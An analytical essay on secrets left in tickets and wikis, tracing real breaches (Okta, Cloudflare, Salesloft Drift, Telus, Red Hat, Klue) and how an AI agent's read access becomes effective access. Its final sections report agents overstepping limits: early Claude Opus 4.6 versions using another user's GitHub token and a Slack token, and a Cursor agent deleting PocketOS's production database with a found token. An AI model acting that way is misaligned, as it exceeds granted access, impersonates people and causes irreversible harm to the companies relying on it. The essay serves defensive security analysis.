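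This service account had about the same permissions as the support agent in the example, which reads tickets and writes replies, but it gave the intruder a way into other companies. The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's customers, and used session tokens from some of those files to take over Okta sessions at five customers. TechTarget names three of the five: 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the tokens could let the attackers change customers' accounts, such as by adding authorised users.

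Okta itself confirms that an attacker took secrets from support files and used them. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that anyone who has a live secret can use it, at least for session tokens that a service hasn't tied to one device or network. Okta has since started making administrators log in again when their network changes.

We can't work out a success rate from the five customers out of 134 (about 4%), because Bradbury doesn't state how many of the files were HAR files or how many tokens were still live. Some of the 134 may have had no secrets in their files.

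The Okta breach also involved recent tickets. Bradbury wrote in his first notice that the files came from recent support cases, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* adds that a Cloudflare employee had recently opened an Okta ticket containing a session token. An intruder would probably have found only expired tokens in four-year-old HAR files.

Okta's customers noticed the break-in before Okta did. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, one day after the break-in began, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Okta assured 1Password that nobody had broken into Okta's systems, so 1Password turned its investigation towards the employee who had uploaded the HAR file.

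During this time, Okta was checking its logs for files opened from within support cases. The intruder opened files from the Files tab instead, which the system logs as a different type of event, and Bradbury writes that Okta missed the downloads for 14 days. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta searched its logs for that address, found the service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day. It then revoked the tokens in the files it knew about, and revoked more two days later because the log of the intruder's last hours had arrived late.

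### Cloudflare's wiki and bug tracker, 2023

The Okta breach led to a second one at Cloudflare. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, write that the attacker obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials through the Okta breach. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them, but out of thousands it missed four:

- a token for Moveworks, an outside service, that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which includes its wiki (Confluence) and its bug tracker (Jira)
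- a service account for Smartsheet, another outside service, with administrator rights in Jira
- a service account for Bitbucket, where Cloudflare keeps source code
- an account for an AWS environment that held no customer data and had no access to Cloudflare's global network

Staff had left these four credentials unchanged because they wrongly believed nobody used them. Even if unused, the credentials would still have worked for an attacker.

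Prince and colleagues don't explain where the attacker found the four credentials, so those may not have come from a ticket. But an early step in the attack did involve a session token in a ticket.

The attacker waited almost four weeks before they began trying the credentials on 14 November. They could not log in to Cloudflare's Okta or customer dashboard, but they got into its AWS environment. The next day, they used the Moveworks token to get through the gateway in front of Atlassian, then logged in with the Smartsheet account.

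Then they searched the wiki for terms including "secret", "client-secret", "token", "remote access" and the names of two programs for remote connections. They opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of 2,059,357 Jira tickets. The tickets covered subjects such as secret rotation, ways around multi-factor login, network access and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach.

The average rate of secrets in tickets is a poor guide to how many were in these 36, which were picked because they were about passwords and access. The same is true when an agent searches for tickets relevant to its task. The searches support the third premise, that a reader with ordinary access can find secrets, but they show only that an intruder could find the places likely to hold them.

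Prince and colleagues report no working secret from these searches. The attacker already had the Bitbucket account, and used it to view 120 code repositories and package 76 of them for download. A few of those contained encrypted secrets. The attacker's attempts to get into the build system, the internal metrics and a server in a new data centre in São Paulo all failed. Cloudflare credits its access rules, its firewalls and the physical security keys that staff need to log in. The security firm CrowdStrike carried out its own review and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

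Cloudflare detected the attacker on 23 November, when an automatic alert went off two minutes after they added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Afterwards Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 credentials, deleted every HAR file on the wiki and searched its Jira tickets for secrets. Prince and colleagues don't report what Cloudflare found in the tickets.

### Searching for secrets as a known technique

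Intruders search wikis and chats for passwords often enough that MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques, has entries for it. *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) covers shared stores such as SharePoint, Confluence, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and lists test and development credentials among what an attacker may find there. *Unsecured Credentials* (2023) has a more specific entry on secrets that people send through email, chat services and tools such as Jira and Trello. Its one example is LAPSUS$, an extortion group that searched victims' Slack, Teams, Jira and Confluence for credentials to extend its access.

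Attackers read these records for other reasons too. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2024) says in its entry on messaging applications that another group, Scattered Spider, searched victims' Slack and Teams for conversations about the break-in. Cloudflare's intruder similarly opened tickets about the response to the Okta breach. ATT&CK lists techniques that attackers have used, but not how often they use them or how often a search finds a live secret.

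The entry on chat messages also includes a sample rule for catching "abnormal search activity" aimed at passwords, but the rule matches sent messages and uploaded files, not searches. It would flag an engineer who pastes a password into a chat and miss an intruder who later searches for it.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

In August 2025, an attacker copied support cases and other records from hundreds of companies within about ten days. The companies all used Drift, a chatbot that answers website visitors, made by the sales software company Salesloft. A connector linked Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases.

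According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and spent March to June 2025 exploring the company's systems. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift used to access its customers' other services. Salesforce accepted these tokens from the attacker as it had from Drift.

Cloudflare, one of the victims, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. That seems unlikely to require access to the text of old support cases, but the token could export all of it.

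In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) judged that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. They write that after exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. They don't explain how they could observe a search of data that had already left Salesforce. Their advice to victims shows how easy such a search is. It includes looking for "AKIA", the letters at the start of long-term AWS key identifiers, and for plain words such as "password" and "secret".

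Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the attacker did there, with times in UTC:

| Time, August 2025 | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare customer's API token with TruffleHog, a free secret scanner. The token was invalid |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential and listed the kinds of record in it |
| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up which fields a support case has and ran a first broad query on cases |
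| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job to hide it |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. It included the subject line, the messages and the customer's contact details, but no attachments, and therefore no HAR files. The attacker deleted the job, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the export from other logs.

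Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare then wrote its own tools to scan the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It rotated each token as it was found and saw no suspicious activity linked to any of them.

The 104 tokens don't include every secret in the stolen text. Cloudflare's tools looked for Cloudflare's own tokens, but customers who paste logs into a support case can also paste AWS keys or database passwords. Cloudflare couldn't revoke those, so it urged customers to rotate any credentials they had ever shared in a case. It notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. Cloudflare didn't publish how many of the 104 tokens were live or how many cases the attacker took, so we can't calculate a rate from the figure.

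### Later break-ins that attackers link to Drift

If the attacker wanted credentials, someone might later have used stolen ones to break into some of the hundreds of other victims. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, says it carried out two such break-ins, at Gainsight and Telus Digital.

Gainsight, a software company whose product connects to customers' Salesforce data, was attacked in November 2025. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports ShinyHunters' claim that it got in using secrets stolen in the Salesloft incident. Gainsight confirmed that intruders took business contact details and the contents of support cases. The stolen secrets could be passwords in the text of support cases, or the Drift tokens themselves. SOCRadar, a security vendor, describes the group's claim as referring to Drift tokens, and notes that nobody had confirmed how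 the attackers got into Gainsight's connections. If the Drift tokens were enough, the attack is not an example of using a secret from a ticket.

On 12 March 2026, Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs customer support for other businesses, disclosed a break-in. The attackers told CyberInsider that they had found Telus credentials for Google Cloud in the Drift data (*Telus Digital confirms security incident as ShinyHunters claims 1PB data theft*). They said they used these credentials to enter a large database, copied its contents and ran TruffleHog over the copy. According to the attackers, this gave them more secrets, which they used to get into other Telus systems.

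If this is true, the credentials still worked months after Google had publicly told Drift's customers to rotate theirs. That could easily happen if the credentials were in a support case that a Telus engineer had opened with another company, because Telus would then have depended on that company to find them and warn it.

Telus acknowledged unauthorised access to a limited number of systems and said it was still investigating which data the intruders had reached. ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026) gives the claimed volume as at least 700 terabytes, which Telus had not confirmed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that samples seen by journalists included call-centre recordings and personal information on customers of at least two dozen businesses. The samples are evidence that the attackers had Telus data, but they don't show how the attackers got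 in.

It is also unclear whether ShinyHunters carried out the Drift theft. In September 2025, Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security (2025) that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group. Members of a related Telegram channel had repeatedly claimed responsibility without giving details. ShinyHunters could have obtained the data from whoever stole it, or Google may have found a link since. But the group was demanding $65 million from Telus, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its reach.

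### Red Hat's consulting reports, 2025

In October 2025, the software company Red Hat announced that someone had copied data from a GitLab server. Its consulting staff used the server, which stores code and documents, to work together on some customer projects. A group calling itself Crimson Collective claimed the theft. The group's description of what it took is much more alarming than Red Hat's:

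| | Crimson Collective's claims | What Red Hat confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 570 GB from 28,000 projects | "Some data" |
| Contents | About 800 reports on customers' systems, some containing tokens and database addresses | Project specifications, sample code, internal messages about consulting, and limited business contact details, as examples of what the server held |
| Secrets | Enough to reach customers' networks | No mention |

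The claims come from Techzine's *What we know so far about Red Hat's GitLab instance breach* and from Aviatrix, a security vendor. Red Hat's *Security update* is the source for the confirmed facts. Red Hat did not mention secrets, but it was still investigating and gave its list only as examples, so the omission is not a denial. Okta's first account of its own breach was also incomplete, and the company later added that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users.

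Some of the attackers' claims have outside support. They published a sample that included reports on many large companies, and it is apparently genuine, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers claim to have plundered Red Hat's GitLab repos* (2025). A consultant's report on a customer's systems might also quote a configuration file that contains a password.

Other sources add less than they seem to. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, states the attackers' figures of 570 GB and 800 reports as fact just after a sentence about what Red Hat confirmed, which makes them look official. Aviatrix writes that the attackers "allegedly" used the credentials to "potentially" reach customers' systems, and names no customer. Red Hat has confirmed that someone copied data, and some of the reports probably contained secrets, but there is no good evidence that anyone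 used those secrets.

### Klue, 2026

Klue sells software that gathers information about competitors for sales teams. It connects to services such as Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint, and stores tokens for them so users don't have to log in each time. Xakep's *Украденные токены и двойное вымогательство* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026, attackers used a stolen GitHub token to add their own code to the part of Klue that manages these connections. The code collected the tokens, which gave the attackers access to customers' Salesforce data without a password or second login step.

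Klue at first blamed an old credential. According to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, the credential reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022, so it would have been active for about four years. The attackers stole contact, sales and support information belonging to customers including LastPass, the password manager company. Neither BetaKit nor Xakep reports that the attackers found secrets in the support information or used any.

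A group called Icarus claimed the theft and demanded ransoms, but Xakep reports that a second group then broke into Icarus's systems and took part of the data. Victims received demands from both groups and couldn't tell which one had the full set. A company that pays one group to delete its support cases therefore can't be sure that the secrets in them are safe.

### Why nobody can usually trace a secret to a ticket

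The table places the secrets in each case on the four stages.

| Secrets | Exposed | Copied | Tested | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session tokens in Okta's support files | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the latest when used | Yes, at five customers |
| Secrets in Cloudflare's wiki and Jira | Unknown | Unknown | No sign | No sign |
| Cloudflare API tokens in its support cases | Yes, 104 | Yes | No sign | No sign |
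| Secrets in other Drift victims' records | Yes, according to Google | Yes, according to Google | Possibly, on 9 August | Claimed by attackers |
| Secrets in Red Hat's consulting reports | Claimed, and likely | Claimed, and likely | Unknown | Alleged, with no named victim |
| Secrets in Klue customers' support data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The firmest evidence on whether anyone used the stolen secrets comes from Okta's support files and Cloudflare's 104 tokens. In both cases, one company ran the support system and issued the secrets. Okta could list the files the intruder had opened, find the tokens in them and check whether anyone had used those tokens to enter a customer's account. Cloudflare could do much the same with its API tokens. When a support case contains another company's key, no single company can see both the theft and the use of the key. Salesforce's logs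 may show that someone exported the case, and AWS's logs may show that someone used the key.

Even the company that issued a secret may not know where an attacker got it. On 9 August 2025, the attacker tested a Cloudflare customer's token, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce. Cloudflare recorded the exact second of the request and the program that made it, but calls the token's source "unclear". The attacker might have taken it from another Drift customer, since Google dates the first thefts to 8 August. It could also have come from public code or an earlier, unrelated break-in.

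To trace a break-in to a ticket, investigators would need to show that the attacker logged in with a particular secret, that the ticket contained that secret, and that the attacker copied the ticket before logging in. They would also have to rule out that the attacker got the secret from another copy. Nobody has published such evidence for Telus Digital, and the company may not have the records to produce it.

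For this reason, the small number of confirmed cases doesn't show that attackers rarely use secrets from tickets. Confirmed cases would be rare if most victims rotated their secrets in time, but also if attackers often used the secrets and nobody traced the attacks back to the tickets. Suppose a stranger logs in to the software company's customer database with the password from the four-year-old ticket. The database's log records a login by the account export_job, just as it does for every export. If the company notices the theft at all, it will probably first check the export program and the laptops of the engineers who maintain it.

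## Why permission to read can amount to permission to act

The Okta break-in showed that an account that can only view and update support cases can give its user a way into other systems. An agent's effective access includes everything it can reach with any live secrets it can read, so it may extend to systems that are not on its permissions list.

An agent's permissions list changes only when an administrator edits it. But the agent's effective access grows whenever an engineer pastes a working password into a ticket it can read, and shrinks whenever someone revokes one.

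### Permission and authority

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), distinguishes permission from authority in computer security. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a system file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although nobody has broken a rule.

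Miller discusses an earlier proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to reach a given object. The list would leave out anyone who reaches the object through a go-between. Go-betweens are common because careful programmers use them to give others only part of their own access. Similarly, a list of accounts with permission to use the software company's customer database would leave out the support agent.

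Unlike Bob, who needs Alice to act for him each time, the agent can reach the database using only the text that an engineer left behind. Miller's model has no such route because it describes idealised systems where knowing a string isn't enough to open anything. In these systems, data "provides only information, not access", and a program can get access to an existing object only if it starts out with that access or receives it from a program that already has it. Two groups of programs with no link between them can therefore never become linked. No connector joins the ticketing service to the customer database, but the database accepts a string of text as proof of identity, so a pasted password links the two.

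Miller also compares ways to estimate what a program could do. Looking up its current permissions is trivial, but unsafe as a basis for decisions because it misses indirect access. Its eventual authority (EA), meaning everything it will in fact be able to cause, is generally impossible to calculate, because it depends on how every program involved behaves. The practical answer is to calculate a larger set that is sure to contain it. One such set, the topology-based bound (TA), follows every permitted path and assumes that programs may do anything along it. A smaller set, the behaviour-based bound (BA), leaves out effects that certain programs can be relied on not to cause. In symbols:

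EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these sets. Effective access is closest to TA, with extra paths for the secrets in text.

### How to work out effective access

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the stores the agent can read.
2. Collect the live secrets in them.
3. Add the systems those secrets open, and note what each secret allows there.
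4. Add whatever the agent could read in those systems to the list of stores.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round adds nothing new.

If R₀ is the set of stores on the permissions list, each round calculates

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ opens(live(Rₖ)),

where live(Rₖ) is the set of live secrets in those stores and opens(...) is the set of systems they give access to. The set never shrinks and the number of systems is finite, so the procedure always stops.

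Suppose the software company has finally changed its customer database password, but another closed ticket contains the password to its staging database, a copy that engineers use to test changes. The support agent still has permission only to read tickets and write replies. In this invented case, the procedure takes four rounds:

| Round | What the agent can newly read | Live secret in it | What the secret opens |
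|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed tickets | Staging database password, in a ticket about a test import | Staging database: read and write |
| 2 | Staging database | Cloud key, in a table of program settings | Cloud storage: read, write and delete |
| 3 | Cloud storage, including a backup of the wiki | Test site password, on a setup page for new staff | Test site: log in as an administrator |
| 4 | Test site | None | Nothing new |

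By the second round, anyone who had permission to read tickets can also delete the company's backups. By the third, they can read every page of the wiki. The wiki may hide the security team's pages from most staff, but its access rules don't apply to someone who opens the backup file directly.

The table also shows which secret to revoke first. If the company changes the staging password, the agent loses access to everything below the first row, as long as no other ticket contains another way in. If the company changes only the test site password, the agent loses access to the test site but keeps the rest.

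A real calculation would be less exact. The company needs to know which strings are secrets and which of those still work. If its scanner misses a password, the answer will be too small, and Miller's bounds are safe only if they leave nothing out. The company also can't follow paths into other companies' systems. If a customer has pasted a cloud key into a ticket, the company can note that the key probably gives access to something, but it has no right to log in and look for more secrets.

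### Whose access the agent reads with

The first step is to list the stores the agent can read, which depend on whose account it uses. Some agents use the account of the person asking, and others use a service account.

Slack takes the first approach for its built-in AI features, which use only data that the member asking can already access. An AI search never returns anything that Slack's regular search would not. This stops one employee from using the AI to read another's private messages.

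An agent with borrowed access can open everything its user can, which is usually far more than the task requires. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, point out that ordinary computers give programs the same broad access. A game of Solitaire runs with all of the user's authority and could read the user's email. They compare two Unix commands for copying a file. The command "cp" receives two file names, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's shell can open the two files first and give the command access to only those. An agent that searches the whole ticket archive needs broad access, as "cp" does, because nobody knows in advance which ticket it will need.

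Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, takes the second approach. It puts the AI model Claude into Slack channels, where people can give it tasks. An administrator groups credentials into bundles and attaches the bundles to a channel, a workspace or all of Slack. In a channel, Claude can use every bundle that applies there, and according to Anthropic, what it can do "never changes based on who asked".

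Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this design. Several people may steer the same task, so no single person's permissions would always be the right ones, and the agent may keep working long after the person who asked has logged off. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. In Miller's terms, the member has authority to read the repository but not permission, and Claude is in Alice's position.

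The same arrangement can expose secrets. Suppose the software company adds Claude to a channel for a product launch and gives it a Jira account that can read every project. A new salesperson in the channel, who has no Jira login, asks why the export failed in March. Claude finds the ticket and quotes its curl command, including the token. To work out her effective access, the company has to start from everything Claude can read in that channel as well as what she can open herself.

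In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. Anthropic warns that whoever can join a channel can use whatever a bundle grants there, and advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. In channels with outside guests, Claude doesn't answer by default, and even with full access it won't search the workspace because, Anthropic explains, the results could include content the guests can't see. Ordinary channels have no equivalent check of employees' own permissions in connected services such as Jira.

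A secret may be visible to the channel even if Claude leaves it out of the reply. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, each result comes with a link that anyone in the channel can open to see the full record of the work, including every tool call. Anthropic also says its session transcripts include Slack search results and data from connected tools.

If an administrator connects a personal account to a shared channel, the channel could reach that person's private documents. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by Tenable, a security vendor that discussed the product with Anthropic before publishing, reports that bundles for services such as Google Drive reuse the credential of the administrator who connected them. Anthropic claims that a shared channel "can never become a side door" into someone's private documents because it uses no personal credentials,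 but that depends on how administrators set it up. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate service account for each tool, which would avoid the problem.

Anthropic now also lets Claude use a person's own connectors in a channel, but only for that person's task and with their approval. In a one-to-one direct message, if the user has connected a Claude account, Claude uses that account and the user's own connectors. The salesperson might therefore get the ticket by asking in the channel but not by asking in a direct message.

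Anthropic plans an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance said the check had been announced but not yet shipped, and advised companies to set up access as if it didn't exist. The check would keep the ticket from the salesperson, but not from a colleague who already has permission to read it.

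Claude Tag protects the credentials in its bundles. They stay in a separate store, and a proxy adds them to Claude's outgoing requests, so the model never receives them. A password in a ticket has no such protection, because the model receives it as part of the text Claude reads.

### What search changes

By default, Claude Tag can search every public channel in a workspace. Anthropic notes that this search can bring up content from channels the agent hasn't been invited to, although it needs an invitation to read a channel's full history. Any Slack user has the same search, so it gives the agent only text that staff could already find.

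But people rarely search old tickets for passwords. If the software company has closed 5,000 tickets, an employee who spends a minute on each would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to read them all. A password in one of them may have gone unnoticed for years even though everyone had access to it.

Keyword search had already removed most of this protection against people looking for passwords. Cloudflare's intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and opened only 36 of about two million Jira tickets. An agent makes more difference when the user isn't looking for secrets. The salesperson asked only about an export, but the agent can try several phrasings, open the results and read each one to the end, including the last line of a stack trace that the engineer who pasted it probably never read.

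The size of this effect is uncertain. A company could measure it by planting harmless marked strings in old tickets and counting how often they turn up in an agent's answers or transcripts.

An administrator can restrict Claude's search to channels it has joined, but Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may then miss context the team expects it to have. Anthropic also reports from its own use that Claude becomes more valuable with each system it can read, and says the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start. Companies therefore have a good reason to give agents broad read access, which makes a password left forgotten in a ticket or chat dangerous.

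### "Employees can already read all this"

If all staff can open the tickets, an agent that uses the requester's account to read them adds little risk that the company hasn't already accepted. It can show people only text they could have opened themselves, so the main change is in how easily they find it.

The objection fails if the agent's account can open more than the requester can, as in the salesperson's case. It fails completely for the support agent in the original example, because its requesters are customers. They couldn't read other customers' closed tickets before the company set up an agent that reads tickets and writes to customers.

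The company probably never accepted the risk, either. An administrator who lets all staff read tickets has probably thought about customers' addresses and complaints, but not about the staging database. The objection does show that the problem is older than AI agents.

### "Most old secrets are dead"

In the places GitGuardian measured, scanners could confirm that only about one secret in ten still worked. This is a serious objection to treating read access to a small archive as permission to act. If each secret has an independent 10% chance of being live, an agent that can read 7 different secrets has about a 52% chance of holding a live one, and an agent that can read 22 has about a 90% chance. If the company revokes old secrets regularly and only 1% are live, the chance with 22 secrets falls to about 20%. Short-lived credentials reduce it further. The identity tokens that Anthropic issues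 for its agents are valid for 10 minutes, so a copy in last month's ticket would be harmless.

Dead secrets also make long chains less likely, because every step has to work. In the table, the agent reaches the backups only if both the staging password and the cloud key are live. If each has a one in ten chance of being live, the chance that both are is 1%. It may well be higher, because the cloud key is in the settings of a running program, which would break if the key were dead. If the cloud key's chance is instead 60%, GitGuardian's figure for cloud credentials in Docker images, the combined chance rises to 6%.

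The objection is therefore stronger against the long chain in the table than against the general argument, which needs only one secret that still works and opens something valuable. A company can't tell from an average whether it has such a secret, since a single old password might open its most important database.

### "A found key needs a network path"

This objection can be right about a particular agent and a particular secret. Claude Tag runs its work in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose outgoing connections pass through a proxy. The proxy blocks any address that the settings don't allow. It carries only web traffic, so SSH and native database protocols can't get through. If an agent in this sandbox found the staging password in a ticket, it couldn't use the password to connect to the database directly, and the chain in the table would stop in the first round.

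Secrets for web services are harder to contain, because they work over the kind of traffic the proxy carries. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that an administrator can allow an address without attaching a credential, and the proxy then forwards requests to it. If an administrator has allowed a cloud provider's address this way, a request that includes a cloud key from a ticket may go through. New sandboxes can also reach a set of package registries and developer sites by default, so an access token for one of those might be usable before an administrator has configured anything.

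An agent that can't reach a system may still pass the secret to someone who can, so the third step of the procedure should include any system that either the agent or someone who reads its output can reach. Network limits keep permission to read from amounting to permission to act only if they block both the agent and its readers, which is much easier for an agent that reports to three database engineers than for one that answers the public.

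### "A well-trained agent will not use it"

A company might accept that its agent can read a live password but expect the agent not to use it. In Miller's terms, this replaces TA with the smaller BA. That is legitimate, but BA excludes an effect only if the company can rely on the program's behaviour. Miller calls everything a program depends on to work correctly its reliance set. A company that ignores the risk from the staging password because of the agent's training has added the agent to its database's reliance set.

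Relying on an agent not to use the secrets it finds may be reasonable if it rarely finds any and they give access to little. It becomes less reasonable with heavy use. Suppose an agent comes across ten secrets a day and leaves them alone 999 times in 1,000. On average, it will use one every 100 days. Some agents have already used credentials nobody gave them, so the failure rate for agents in general isn't zero.

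Telling the agent to ignore passwords helps, but Anthropic describes the custom instructions in Claude Tag as guidance, "not an enforced guardrail", and tells administrators to block actions with access controls. Training may be more reliable than an instruction, but before relying on it, a company would want tests in which using a found password is the quickest way to finish a blocked task, because that is when an agent has most reason to use one.

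The tests would also have to cover what the agent writes. An agent that never logs in with a password it finds may still paste an error log, including any secrets in it, into a reply because the customer asked to see the log.

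## Agents that used credentials nobody gave them

An agent can come across a secret, search for one, or use one without permission, and news reports often don't distinguish between the three. Suppose an engineer at the software company asks a coding agent, which can run commands, to find out why the export failed. If the agent opens the old ticket to read the error message and the database password is a few lines below, it has come across a secret. If its own login then fails and it looks through files for another password, it is searching for one. If it logs in with a password from a colleague's notes without asking anyone, it is using one without permission.

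Any agent with broad read access will probably come across secrets, so finding one is no sign of bad behaviour. Searching for them may not be either, because an engineer may want the agent to find old passwords before a clean-up. Evidence for the fifth premise, that an agent may use a secret it has found, therefore has to show an agent using one. Planted text can mislead an agent into doing so, but nobody reports any planted text in the cases below.

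Permission to use a secret can come from the person who sets the agent's task or from the secret's owner. An agent working for a thief has the thief's permission but not the owner's. A coding agent that uses a colleague's token to finish a job may not have permission from either person.

### Two tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives the most direct account of unpermitted use. It describes the model's abilities and failings and was published with the model in February 2026. Late in training, Anthropic let its staff work with several early versions of the model and asked them to report anything concerning or surprising. They sent in hundreds of observations. Two of the cases described in the system card involve access tokens.

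In one case, someone asked Claude to open a pull request (a proposed change to code) on GitHub, but Claude couldn't because it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a misplaced GitHub access token on an internal system and used that. Anthropic writes that Claude knew the token belonged to a different user. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established this, though it can read the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

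In the other case, Claude needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used the token to ask a Slack bot that answers questions from the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the name of the person Claude was working for.

The GitHub case is the clearer breach because Claude took a token from someone who had no part in the task, and GitHub's logs would presumably attribute Claude's actions to that person. In the Slack case, Claude posted as the user it was working for, and Anthropic notes that it had deliberately given Claude broad permissions on the computer, which arguably covered the token. But colleagues saw a message that appeared to come from the user, who hadn't written it. Anthropic lists both cases as examples of Claude acting "irresponsibly" and reports no damage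 from either.

Another incident on the same list suggests that a written warning isn't enough to stop this kind of behaviour. Claude used a feature of an internal tool in a way the tool clearly didn't support. To do so, it had to set an environment variable whose name included a warning that anyone using it for an unsupported purpose would be fired. A note in a ticket restricting a password to the database team might not work any better.

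Anthropic also looked for incidents that staff hadn't reported. It had another Claude model review about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, then analysed the flagged actions. It found "occasional incidents" of the same kinds, including aggressive acquisition of tokens, but doesn't say how many.

A count of unpermitted token uses is helpful only when compared with the number of times the agent lacked access it needed and could reach somebody else's token. Suppose a review of 100,000 actions finds five unpermitted uses, or one in 20,000. Most of those actions, such as opening a file or running a test, gave the agent no reason to use a token. If the agent lacked access and had somebody else's token in reach only 20 times, it used the token in a quarter of those cases. A company that wants to know how its own agent would treat a password in a ticket needs the rate for those cases,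 not for all actions.

Anthropic considered the model about as trustworthy as its predecessor overall. It found that instructions could partly correct the model's excess initiative in coding, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. Instructions didn't help when the model operated a computer through its screen, where it sometimes worked around obstacles, for example by making up an email. The card covers one model and doesn't report how often that model used tokens it hadn't been given, so it doesn't show whether other models do this more or less often.

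### The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent running on the same model deleted a company's main database with a token it had found. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. It used an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, and stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, which heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retells.

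According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, where engineers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, and found the token it needed elsewhere in the company's data. An article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) adds that the agent scanned the company's code and took the token from a file unrelated to its task.

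The deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold both the live data that customers depended on and Railway's backups of it. The newest remaining copy was three months old.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could also delete volumes, that they would never have stored it if they had known, and that Railway gave no warning when they created it. So even if PocketOS had listed every secret the agent could read, it would have misjudged the agent's effective access, because it would have listed the token as a way to change web addresses.

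Most of these details come only from Crane. He had just lost his customers' data and blamed both suppliers for it, so he had a reason to stress their failings over his own company's decision to keep the token in a file. Other sources support some of his account. heise online notes that Railway's documentation shows the backups are in the same volume as the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which is not a denial that it happened.

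The agent's own explanation of why it did this is weaker evidence. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a new text based on the record of the session, and it can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. That makes "confession", the word several reports use for the agent's answer, misleading. Someone with only the session log could check whether the agent opened the documentation, but not whether it "guessed".

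The accounts also differ on which rule the agent broke. According to heise online, Cursor's instructions to the agent forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The AI Incident Database describes a wider rule against any destructive or irreversible command without approval. If heise online is right, the rule didn't cover what the agent did, because deleting a volume at a cloud provider isn't a git command. The case would then be poor evidence that agents ignore plain instructions.

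More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't confirm whether it could recover the data. PocketOS resumed work with the three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the missing bookings from emails, calendars and payment records. It is unclear from these early accounts whether Railway later recovered the data.

The incident matters for the fifth premise because nobody had steered the agent towards the token. If Crane's account is accurate, an agent with an ordinary task went looking for a secret, found one that its owner kept for something else, and used it on a system outside the task. Anthropic had found the model less likely than earlier ones to take directly destructive actions. That may well be true, but a model that takes such actions less often can still occasionally delete a database.

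### Secrets exposed without being used

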